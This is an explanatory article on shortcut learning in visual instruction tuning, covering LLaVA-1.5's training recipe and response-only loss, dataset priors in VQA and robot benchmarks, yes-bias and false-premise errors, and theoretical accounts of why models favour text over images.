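# Shortcuts between instructions and responses in multimodal instruction tuning

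## How a vision-language model is tuned on instructions

Visual instruction tuning trains a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) to follow instructions. Each training example contains an image, an instruction about the image, and the response the model should give. In the standard version, only the response counts towards the training score. The method dates from 2023, and the open models of 2025 and 2026 are still trained with some form of it.

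A known weakness of instruction tuning is that a model can often predict the response from the wording of the instruction, or from regularities in the dataset, without inferring anything from the image. Researchers call a prediction rule of this kind a shortcut. It scores well on the training data but fails when the cue it relies on no longer accompanies the right answer. The opportunity for shortcuts depends on what the model receives during training and which of its predictions count toward the loss.

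### Encoder, connector, language model

LLaVA-1.5 is the usual example of a vision-language model tuned on instructions. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) built it from a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The model is old, but researchers still use it as a testbed. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) both rely on its training recipe.

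The vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network already trained on a very large set of captioned web images. It divides a 336 × 336 pixel picture into 576 squares (24 × 24), each 14 pixels wide, and turns each square into a list of 1,024 numbers. The connector, a small two-layer network, converts each of these into a list of 4,096 numbers, the length the language model uses internally for a token (a word or a piece of a word). The language model, which in the smaller version is Vicuna 1.5 with 7 billion parameters, then processes the 576 converted lists in the same stream as the text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a model of the same design, in which the language model takes in image patches exactly as if they were token embeddings.

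Only the connector starts untrained. Vicuna already has what it learned from text, including what people tend to write about the colors of plates.

### Two stages of training

The first stage trains the connector to produce lists of numbers that the language model can use. LLaVA-1.5 does this on 558,000 pairs of images and captions. The instruction is a stock request for a brief description, and the response is the caption. Only the connector is trained, while the encoder and language model stay frozen. The recipe comes from the first LLaVA model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this stage as training a visual tokenizer to suit the frozen language model.

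The second stage trains the connector and the language model together on 665,000 samples with real instructions. The encoder stays frozen, though some successors train it too. On a machine with eight A100 processors, the first stage took about 6 hours and the second about 20. This short training time largely explains why so many experiments use this model.

### One triplet on its way through

Take an image V of a table with a plate on it. The instruction I is "What color is the plate? Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The response A is "White". The training code strings these together with some fixed text, roughly like this:

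| What stands in the sequence | Scored? |
|---|---|
| A system message telling the model to act as a helpful assistant | no |
| A marker that opens the user's turn | no |
| V, as 576 image vectors | no |
| I, the question and the request for a short answer | no |
| A marker that opens the assistant's turn | no |
| A₁, "White" | yes |
| A₂, a stop token that ends the response | yes |

In the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues randomly put the image before or after the first question. If the tokenizer encodes "White" as one token, the training loss is computed on two of the sequence's roughly six hundred positions.

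A language model predicts the next token at every position. Masking means that the training code discards the predictions for the tokens marked "no", but those tokens stay in the input. The model still takes in the image and the question when it predicts "White", and an error on "White" still sends corrections back through the parameters that processed them.

Training also uses teacher forcing, which means that the model predicts each token of the response given the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have produced itself. When it predicts the stop token, the preceding token is "White", even if its own first choice was "Blue". In a longer response such as "The plate is white", it predicts "white" given "The plate is". This makes training efficient because one pass through the network yields every prediction at once. When the model is in use, it has to continue from its own output.

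Many training samples contain several questions about one image. The training loss still includes every answer but not the questions, and the earlier questions and their correct answers become part of the context for later ones.

### The response-only loss

Written out, the loss for one triplet is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L_A} \log p_\theta(A_i \mid V, I, A_{<i})$$

Here $L_A$ is the number of tokens in the response, $A_i$ is the i-th token, $A_{<i}$ are the correct response tokens before it, and $\theta$ are the parameters being trained. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives this form for the standard method.

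The quantity inside the sum is cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. Suppose the model gives "White" a probability of 0.5. The loss for that token is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the model then gives the stop token a probability of 0.9, the loss rises by 0.11 to a total of 0.80. If it had instead given nearly all the probability to "Blue" and only 0.02 to "White", the first term would have been 3.9. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

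The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct token. A model that gives "White" a probability of 0.5 because half the plates in its training data are white gets the same loss as one that reaches 0.5 by using the image of the plate. This is why Zhou and colleagues suspect that the response-only loss encourages shortcuts.

Papers differ on how to add up the terms. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) divides the sum by the length of the response, so that a two-token answer weighs as much as a two-hundred-token description. Adding up the terms for all tokens in a batch without this division gives the description a hundred times as many terms as the answer. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from 2025, was trained with a compromise based on the square root of the length.

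Liu and colleagues briefly explain that they leave the instruction out of the loss because the model should learn what the assistant answers and where it stops. Leaving it out also makes practical sense. A person will type the instruction, so the model never has to produce one. Much of the instruction is also fixed wording, and scoring it would mostly reward the model for repeating the same request thousands of times. Zhou and colleagues, who do add a loss on the instruction, remove the fixed wording first.

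### What the data look like

The 665,000 samples of LLaVA-1.5's second stage, known as LLaVA-mix-665k, come from ten sources. Most of them are older academic datasets that Liu and colleagues converted into instructions. Grouped by type, using their counts, the mixture looks like this:

| Type of data | Sources | Samples | Fixed request in the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with short answers | VQAv2, GQA, OKVQA, OCRVQA | 244K | Answer in a single word or phrase |
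| Dialogue, description and reasoning written by GPT-4 | LLaVA-Instruct | 158K | None |
| Grounding (linking words to regions of the image) | RefCOCO, Visual Genome | 134K | Describe this region, or give the coordinates of a described region |
| Multiple choice | A-OKVQA | 66K | Answer with the option's letter |
| Text-only conversation | ShareGPT | 40K | None |
| Captions | TextCaps | 22K | Give a one-sentence caption |

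Each sample is a conversation, and all the questions about one image usually share a conversation, so there are many more questions than samples. The multiple-choice set includes each question once for each of its answer options to make up for a shortage of such data, which inflates its count.

The 158,000 model-written samples come from a text-only version of GPT-4, which worked from captions and lists of object positions without receiving the images. Liu and colleagues asked it for 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 pieces of more complex reasoning, all phrased as though the assistant could see the image. These are the only open-ended responses to images in the mixture. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) puts them at about a quarter of the visual instructions and classes the rest as restricted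 or brief.

### How much of the wording is template

A template is wording that recurs across many instructions. Zhou and colleagues distinguish system templates, such as the role markers and the message about being a helpful assistant, from task templates, which specify the kind of task and the form of the answer. They found the task templates by picking out the most frequent sentences in the training set.

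In the plate example, the request for a single word or phrase takes up nine of the instruction's fourteen words. Across the mixture, 466,000 of the 665,000 samples, or 70%, come from sources with a fixed request of this sort. (That is a share of samples. The share of words would be a different number.)

Some questions are themselves templates. The list that Zhou and colleagues drew up for LLaVA-mix-665k includes five stock questions about books, such as "Who wrote this book?" They fit OCRVQA, where the question barely changes from one book cover to the next. This repetition leaves very little in the instruction for a model to learn from, though the model still has to read the cover to name the author.

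InstructBLIP, an earlier model, was trained on short answers with prompts that left the expected length unclear. When a user asked whether a scene was unusual and wanted a detailed explanation, it answered "yes". Liu and colleagues added an explicit request for short answers so that the model could tell when a short answer was wanted. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, adding VQAv2 data raised the score from 809.6 to 1197.0, and adding the format request raised it to 1323.8. On MM-Vet, which tests open conversation, the request lowered the score from 27.7 to 26.3. The request specifies the form of the response and contains no information about the image.

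The mixture as a whole also seems to contain a lot of redundancy. When Liu and colleagues trained on a random half of it, the model kept more than 98% of its performance.

### How current open models are tuned

The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts at a much larger scale. The first stage again trains only the connector, now on about 67 billion tokens of captions and other image-text data. Further pretraining, which LLaVA-1.5 did not have, then trains every part of the model on roughly two trillion tokens from a mixture that already includes visual question answering. Supervised instruction tuning follows, with about 1.2 million samples, a third of them text only. Some of the responses spell out a long chain of reasoning before the answer. The last steps are distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and reinforcement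 learning.

LLaVA-1.5 learns nearly everything about connecting images with questions from the 665,000 samples in LLaVA-mix-665k. Qwen3-VL has already been trained on a vast amount of visual material before instruction tuning, so a shortcut found in LLaVA-1.5 may or may not appear there. In *LoopVL* (2026), all of LLaVA-mix-665k makes up 3.3% of the tokens for supervised tuning.

The kind of data has also changed. *Youtu-VL* (2026) reports that open datasets often give only yes/no or single-word answers, which are too short to teach reasoning. *VIVAS* (2026) rewrites the responses in open datasets to make them longer and include the reasoning.

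Architectures now vary more than they did. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes a 12-billion-parameter model that takes in raw image patches with no separate encoder. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, turn images into discrete tokens that share a vocabulary with the text. At least some of the newer designs still use the response-only loss. In the OpenMOSS team's *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), the image never enters the text sequence and the language model accesses it through separate attention layers, but supervised tuning still uses cross-entropy over the assistant's responses. Reinforcement learning is a common step but not a universal one, and MOSS-VL does not use it.

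Developers add reinforcement learning because supervised tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint without peer review, argues that the supervised loss cannot fully measure whether a response is faithful to the evidence or holds up under complex reasoning. A popular reinforcement learning method is GRPO, which *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* describes alongside the supervised loss. For each image and instruction, the model generates a group of responses without teacher forcing. Each response gets a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and applies the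 result to every token of that response.

If two of four attempts at the plate question end in "White", those two get +1 and become more likely with training, while the other two get −1 and become less likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, there is no difference to learn from. A reward this simple checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess about the plate gets the same reward as a correct answer based on a careful look at it.

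## What counts as a shortcut, and the forms it takes

A lucky guess about the plate differs from an answer based on the image in how the model reached it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts in those terms. It treats any trained network as a decision rule, meaning a mapping from inputs to outputs, and calls the rule a shortcut if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

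For example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the star was always at the top right or bottom left and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than chance when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned to go by position instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network had no way to learn from them which one the researchers wanted. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

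This definition separates shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source, while a shortcut works on both and fails only when the new data differ systematically from the old. The usual check for overfitting, testing on a random held-out part of the dataset, therefore misses shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues name both as possible causes of trouble in visual instruction tuning, but finding them takes different tests. Collecting more data may not help much with shortcuts either. For example, cows usually stand on grass, so a far larger collection of cow photos would still mostly show grass.

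### From Clever Hans to visual question answering

The idea of a shortcut is much older than neural networks. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't.

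Researchers in visual question answering (VQA) took away the image, which a model should need, whereas Pfungst took away the cue that Hans should not have needed. *VQA* (2015), which introduced one of the main datasets, reports that a network given only the question got 48.76% of open-ended answers right. A network given only the image did worse than answering "yes" to everything. On a smaller dataset, *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) found that a question-only model reached 17.15%, against 19.43% for the best model with images. The question-only model also beat people who had to guess without the image, by more than 9 percentage points. People have plenty of common sense about rooms and furniture, so the model's advantage presumably came from patterns specific to that dataset.

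*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the VQA questions that began with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began with "How many". A model can use this link between a question's opening words and its answer even if the answers are balanced across the whole dataset. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried to give each question a second, similar image for which the answer was different. Crowd workers chose the second image from the 24 nearest neighbors of the original.

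MCB, the best model tested, scored 60.36% on the original dataset, but the same trained model scored 54.22% on the balanced one. Training on the balanced data raised its score to 59.14%, partly because there was twice as much data. With a balanced training set of the original size, it reached 56.08%. A question-only model trained on the balanced data still scored 43.01%, so the pairs had weakened but not removed the language prior, which is what a model expects the answer to be from text alone.

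The balanced training and test sets still had similar distributions of answers, so a model that relied on the common answers would still benefit. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP, for "changing priors", which rearranged the data so that the common answers changed between training and testing. In one version, the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. On the version made from the balanced dataset, MCB's accuracy fell from 59.71% to 36.33%, and a question-only model's fell from 43.01% to 15.95%. The test is harsh because the training frequencies are misleading, which also penalizes a model that uses them only when the image is unclear. Even so, a drop of 23 points is hard to explain unless MCB had relied on them heavily.

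Researchers working on text alone found the same problem. In natural language inference, a model predicts whether one sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple classifier that received only the hypothesis and still did well, because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a contradiction by adding "not" and a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose (to provide for her family).

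Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also work on sentences that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on such data did much better on other language models' sentences than on the human-written sentences in SNLI. This is a reason to suspect similar regularities in the 158,000 samples that GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA-mix-665k.

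### What the model leaves out

A model can draw on the image, the instruction and the earlier words of the response. A model taking a shortcut can ignore the image, the instruction or both.

The most familiar shortcut goes from the instruction to the response without using the image. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a pure language model answers a visual question correctly from the text. A tuned model receives the image, but the text can still outweigh it. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) examined how five instruction-tuned models completed text about images. In both sizes of Gemma 3 tested, completions were less accurate when the linguistic prior was stronger. The paper concludes that the prior can override the benefit of visual evidence.

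Robots provide the clearest case of a shortcut that leaves out the instruction. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model with an added part that controls a robot. Developers often collect its training data by having a person repeat one task many times in a fixed scene. If a cabinet in view always goes with "open the cabinet", the model can choose the action from the scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on what the model can learn from the instruction:

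$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side measures how much information the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the scene v is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. When each scene has only one instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too.

Lian and colleagues tested how far a robot could get this way by training models without instructions. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated household tasks, the model without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the normal model. On three of the four parts of another benchmark, LIBERO, it scored between 86% and 99.6%, close to the normal model. In the fourth part, LIBERO Goal, several tasks share the same scene, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. There the model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared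 with 97.4% for the normal model.

Lian and colleagues' experiments show that most of these tasks don't require language, which is slightly different from their conclusion that standard models often ignore it. The normal model could hardly have reached 97.4% on LIBERO Goal without using the instructions, and its training data covered all four parts of the benchmark. It seems to have learned to use the instructions when the scene allowed more than one task.

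A third experiment used more varied robot recordings. The model without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 with instructions. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, though the first is more than 50% higher. In simulated scenes that looked different from the training data, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while a model of the same design trained with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time.

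Ignoring the instruction is sometimes harmless, as with the stock requests in LLaVA-1.5's first training stage.

In another form of shortcut, the model ignores both the image and the instruction and predicts later words of the response from earlier ones. Teacher forcing makes this easy during training because it supplies the correct earlier words. In a description of a man in a wetsuit riding a wave, for example, the model can predict "surfboard" after "riding a wave on a" from ordinary English. The loss is low even if the model has extracted nothing from the photo. Long descriptions contain many such words. A two-token answer like "White" has only the stop token, which the model can predict from the request for a short answer and the preceding word.

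All of these shortcuts use too little of the input, but models can also use too much of it. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, attached irrelevant photos to questions that needed only text, and put misleading text in front of questions that needed only the image. Both changes lowered the scores of the 15 models they tested, and the misleading text lowered them far more. A model that changes its answer to a text question because of an unrelated photo cannot distinguish relevant input from irrelevant input.

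### Knowledge and statistics

Shortcuts also differ in where the model learned them. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge-based shortcuts from statistical ones. A knowledge-based shortcut uses facts from language pretraining. For example, a model asked "How tall is the refrigerator?" can give the usual height of a refrigerator. A statistical shortcut uses regularities in how a particular dataset pairs questions with answers.

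Brown and colleagues found examples of the second kind by training a text-only model on part of each benchmark and testing it on the rest. VSI-Bench contains spatial questions about videos, and the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". CV-Bench includes questions about which object is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that include one. A model that always answered "books" would get 94% of the book questions right without learning anything about depth.

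General knowledge gives no reason to expect books to be closer than other things, so the pattern probably reflects how people photograph rooms or how the designers selected the objects. Software generates the questions in both benchmarks from templates. Training questions made with the same software have the same regularities, so a model can learn the shortcut without access to the test.

Comparing language models of different sizes also helps separate the two sources. Brown and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision without images. Scores rose with the size of the language model on MMMU, a benchmark that requires a lot of subject knowledge, as one would expect if the larger models knew more, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench.

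The line between knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts isn't always sharp. VSI-Bench also includes questions about the sizes of objects, and dishwashers barely vary in size. A model might have learned the standard size in pretraining, or the average from the dataset's own answers. "White" for a plate could also come from either source, since people write about white plates and Agrawal and colleagues point out that VQA models overwhelmingly answered "white" to questions about color. The distinction matters when deciding how far instruction tuning is to blame. Knowledge-based shortcuts exist before instruction tuning, which can at most strengthen them or leave them uncorrected, while a model learns a statistical shortcut only from data that contain the pattern.

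### Answering "yes" and accepting a false premise

People who write questions while looking at an image rarely ask about things that aren't there. Goyal and colleagues report that in the original VQA dataset, the answer to questions beginning with "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. On questions beginning with "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes" would score 87% without processing the rest of the question or the image.

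Vision-language models have inherited this habit or a similar one. POPE, a 2023 benchmark, tests for it with yes/no questions about whether a given object is in the image, including objects that are common in general but absent from that image. LRV-Instruction was an early attempt to remove such errors by fine-tuning. More recently, *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested InternVL3.5-14B with questions about images. Each question contained one false detail, so the right answer was always "No". The simplest questions named a single object, while the longest described several objects with their attributes and relations, all correct except one. On one set of images, the model answered about 80% of the simplest questions correctly and about 20% of the longest. On another set, accuracy fell from about 58% to about 15%.

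A model that always said "yes" would have scored low on the simple questions too. It seems more likely that the model says "yes" when most of the description fits. It might instead be losing track of details in long questions, and a test in which the answer is always "No" cannot distinguish between these explanations. For their main benchmark, Xiao and colleagues therefore paired each false question with a true one and required the model to get both right, choosing from five options each time, so random guessing would score 4%.

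Some questions in this benchmark assume the false detail is true, such as asking what is next to the blue plate when the plate is white. InternVL3.5-14B got 21.8% of these pairs right, compared with 74.5% when the questions asked whether several objects were present. The model trained on LRV-Instruction data got 4.0%, no better than guessing, though it is much older. A false premise is harder to reject than a false suggestion, perhaps because the question calls for something other than a yes or no.

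When a model's answer follows the text against the image, the text may agree with what the model learned in pretraining, or the model may be going along with whatever the user claims. In *V-FAT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) call the first cause internal corpus bias and the second external instruction bias. They tried to separate the two with three kinds of questions, based on about 800 images that mostly show something odd, such as an object in an unusual color. Level 1 pairs an odd image with a neutral question, so only the model's expectations favor a wrong answer. Level 2 pairs an ordinary image with a question that makes a false claim about it. Level 3 pairs an odd image with a question that claims everything is as usual, so both biases favor the same wrong answer.

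Here are the results for four of the twelve models, as percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice and then open-ended questions:

| Model | Level 1: odd image, neutral question | Level 2: ordinary image, false claim | Level 3: odd image, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77 / 69 | 83 / 78 | 77 / 66 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92 / 80 | 79 / 71 | 95 / 77 |
| Seed 1.6 | 62 / 58 | 70 / 63 | 51 / 44 |
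| Qwen3 VL 8B | 80 / 71 | 77 / 48 | 74 / 62 |

Wang and colleagues expected Level 3 to be the hardest, and it was by a wide margin for Seed 1.6. But on open-ended questions, seven of the twelve models did worst at Level 2, where the image was ordinary and only the question was misleading. The effects of the two biases are not simply additive, and models differ in which bias affects them more.

Comparing Levels 1 and 3 is more informative because the image is odd in both. Level 2 has no counterpart with an ordinary image and a neutral question, so it isn't clear how much of its error rate the false claim caused. Wang and colleagues blame the second bias on training that rewards models for following instructions. That is plausible, but they tested finished models, so their results do not show which stage of training produced the behavior.

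### Errors and priors that are not shortcuts

People most often confuse shortcuts with hallucination, which Xiao and colleagues define as generating answers that the image doesn't support. Hallucination describes the answer, whereas a shortcut is a way of reaching one. A shortcut can cause a hallucination, as when a model says a blue plate is white. A model can also hallucinate without a shortcut, as when its vision encoder misses a small object. Most answers from a good shortcut are correct, which is why the model learned it.

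Memorizing a test item helps a model only on that question, whereas a rule such as "books are closer" also helps on new questions of the same kind. This is why Brown and colleagues scored each question with a model that had not trained on it.

Using prior knowledge is often the right thing to do. *Ask Your Neurons* notes that many of the answers its question-only model gave were plausible and resembled the common sense people use to guess at things they haven't seen. Bayes' rule shows how a model should combine such expectations with an image:

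$$p(A \mid V, I) \propto p(V \mid A, I)\; p(A \mid I)$$

The last term is the language prior, and the term before it measures how well the image fits each answer. Suppose 60% of plates are white and 10% are blue. A clear photo of a blue plate might be 100 times as likely under the answer "blue" as under "white". Blue then scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 against 0.6 for white, which gives blue a probability of about 94% (leaving other colors aside). If the photo is dark and blurry, the ratio might be only 2 to 1. Blue then scores 0.2 against 0.6, so "white" is the better answer even though the image slightly favors blue.

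A model that relies on the shortcut gives the same answer to both photos, while a model that uses a prior legitimately follows the image when the image is clear. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people use context too. They recognize objects faster in familiar surroundings, but removing the surroundings affects their judgments much less than a network's.

### Hard cases

If a model outputs "White" when asked the color of a white plate, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut, because the intended rule gives the same answer. That depends on what the same model would output if the plate were blue. Calling a rule a shortcut is therefore a claim about cases that may not be in the dataset, which is why Goyal and colleagues looked for second images.

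For 22% of the questions, the crowd workers reported that none of the 24 similar images was suitable. One example is "What color is the banana?", since nearly all bananas in photos are yellow. A model that always answers "yellow" is still using a shortcut, because green bananas exist, but the shortcut will rarely fail.

Some questions contain their own answer, such as "How many legs does the three-legged stool have?" "Three" is correct for any image that fits the question. Answering from the text isn't a shortcut by the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, because it never fails here. Brown and colleagues would still count it as one, because they define a shortcut as any pattern that makes the image redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding. Their definition suits benchmark designers who want to remove bad questions. The older definition is better for judging what a model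 has learned, because it doesn't count answering such a question from the text as a flaw.

The two definitions also give different results when the shortcut lies inside the image. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The image was far from redundant, but the network had learned very little about pneumonia.

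In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo et al. (2026) found something similar in current vision-language models. They asked models to count things in pictures that resemble familiar ones, such as the stripes in an Adidas-like logo. Removing the images' backgrounds raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, nearly doubling it. The backgrounds had apparently prompted the models to give the number that is correct for the familiar picture. This is a knowledge-based shortcut, but it needs the image to trigger it, so a test that removes the image would miss it.

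## Whether supervising only the response causes shortcuts

Researchers have found shortcuts in models trained in very different ways, so finding one in a vision-language model doesn't show what caused it. Zhou and colleagues put part of the blame on the response-only loss. Their evidence for this is the visual question that a text-only language model answered correctly. The example shows that a shortcut was available, but not that a tuned model would take it or that a different loss would prevent it.

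A full causal argument needs five premises, and their support varies a lot:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| The loss scores the answer and ignores how the model reached it | True by definition |
| The text alone can bring the loss down to a certain level, so the image can only remove what is left | Proved |
| The model learns the text route first because it starts as a language model | Conjectured, with related results for smaller networks |
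| Once the text route predicts well, little gradient is left to train the visual route | Proved for simplified networks, measured in image classifiers, conjectured for vision-language models |
| In long responses, most tokens follow from earlier tokens | Plausible but unmeasured |

### The loss depends only on the answer

Any loss computed only from a model's outputs doesn't measure how the model produced them, whether or not the instruction is masked. With the instruction unmasked, a model could still predict "Who wrote this book?" from how common the question is, without using the book cover.

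The premise is also weaker over many examples than over one. Suppose a model gives "white" a probability of 0.9 and "blue" 0.1 for every plate. Its loss is 0.11 on a white plate but 2.3 on a blue one. Guessing therefore raises the average loss, and the argument depends on how much.

### How much the image can lower the loss

Suppose a predictor q receives the instruction but no image. Its average loss splits into two parts:

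$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(A \mid I)] = H(A \mid I) + \mathbb{E}_I\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(A \mid I)\,\|\,q(A \mid I))\big]$$

The first part, the conditional entropy H(A|I), is the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the instruction and how often each response follows it in the dataset. The second part measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from those frequencies. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the best text-only predictor has an average loss of H(A|I).

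By the same reasoning, the best predictor with access to the image has an average loss of H(A|V,I). The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information:

$$H(A \mid I) - H(A \mid V, I) = I(A; V \mid I) \le H(A \mid I)$$

This is the most the image can reduce the loss once a model has learned the text frequencies. The inequality holds because the entropy of a discrete response can't be negative. Lian and colleagues used a corresponding limit for robots, with the roles of the image and the instruction swapped.

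For the plate question, assume that the image always makes the color clear, so H(A|V,I) is zero. If half the plates are white and half are blue, the text leaves one bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. (One bit is 0.69 in the units of the training loss.) If 90% are white and 10% are blue, the uncertainty is

$$H(A \mid I) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

If 90% of the correct answers are "white", a model that always answers "white" is right 90% of the time without using the image. Learning to use the image can then lower the loss by less than half as much as it could with balanced data.

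Other questions, at the opposite extreme, have text that gives no hint of which answer is correct. *V-GIFT* (2026) adds such questions to the training data. In one of its tasks, software rotates a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random, and the model has to give the angle. The text leaves two bits of uncertainty, and guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The image provides more than four times as much information about the answer here as in the skewed plate question, although the loss is the same and still leaves out the instruction.

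So the bound is solid, but it depends on how the dataset pairs questions with answers. Masking the instruction doesn't change it.

Zhou and colleagues use a related quantity to measure how much a trained model relies on the image:

$$VC = \log p_\theta(A \mid V, I) - \log p_\theta(A \mid V = \varnothing, I)$$

They call this average the visual contribution, and in practice they replace the image with random noise in the second term. If the model's probabilities matched the dataset's both with and without the image, the average would equal I(A;V|I). For a real model, it can also rise because the model has become worse at answering without an image, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean better use of the image.

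### The language model's head start

LLaVA-1.5 begins training with a capable language model and an untrained connector, so it would probably improve its text-based answers first. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a general version of this idea, the Greedy Learner Hypothesis, in which a network with several kinds of input relies more on whichever one lowers the loss fastest.

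In a toy version of the plate question, the model's logit, the score it converts into a probability of "white", is b + wx. The input x is +1 for a white plate and −1 for a blue one, b is what the model has learned from the text, and w is what it has learned to do with the image. Both b and w start at zero, so the first prediction is 50%. If 90% of the plates are white, the gradient has a size of 0.4 for b and 0.5 for w, so the model starts learning from the image slightly faster than from the text.

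Now suppose the color reaches the language model at a tenth of the strength, so that x is only ±0.1. The gradient for w is a tenth as large, and each change in w moves the logit a tenth as far. The visual route therefore starts out learning a hundred times more slowly than before, and the model learns the text route well before the visual one. In this example, which route the model learns first depends on the strength of the visual signal. A pretrained prior makes the difference larger, because b then starts close to its final value.

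Theory about deeper networks supports the same conclusion. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* cites a proof that linear networks can go through a phase of using only one input during joint training, and that this can leave a lasting bias. Linear networks are much simpler than language models. *Modality Competition* (2022) also explains mathematically how joint training can fail when inputs compete.

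*Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) directly varied the starting point of joint training. It trained an audio network and a visual network separately, saved each at five points, and started joint training from each of the 25 combinations. How long each network had trained alone strongly affected the balance between them. Synergy, the information available only from combining sound and image, was highest after an intermediate amount of separate training. By this standard, pairing Vicuna, with its long text pretraining, with an untrained connector would be a very unbalanced start, though findings from an audio-visual classifier may not carry over to a language model.

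*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) goes further, suggesting that pretraining on text and adding vision later produces representations that fail to encode synergistic information. In its experiments on stereo and multiview images, where neither source has a built-in advantage, early training had lasting effects on how networks combined the sources. The conclusion now looks too strong as a prediction about vision-language models, because Gemini-3-Flash's high scores on Wang and colleagues' odd images would be hard to reach without combining the question with the image.

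The language prior's head start over the visual route is also smaller than it first appears. In the first training stage, the connector trains on captioning with a stock instruction that gives no clue to which caption is right. The vision encoder is already pretrained, and newer models have had much more visual training. None of this removes the language prior, but it gives the visual route some training before the instruction data arrive.

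### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to prefer simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines this tendency precisely for artificial datasets. It measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of that feature. A feature that separates two classes with one straight piece is simpler than one that needs four.

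In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images made by stacking two pictures. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other combined a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time across the test examples, so that it no longer indicated the class. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference, which showed that the network had learned to use only the digits.

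Shah and colleagues also built datasets in which the simplest feature was less reliable than the complex ones. At their default noise level, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple feature and 100% using the complex features. Networks still relied on the simple feature alone. This suggests that in visual instruction tuning, a model may stay with a shortcut even when a better rule is available in the same data.

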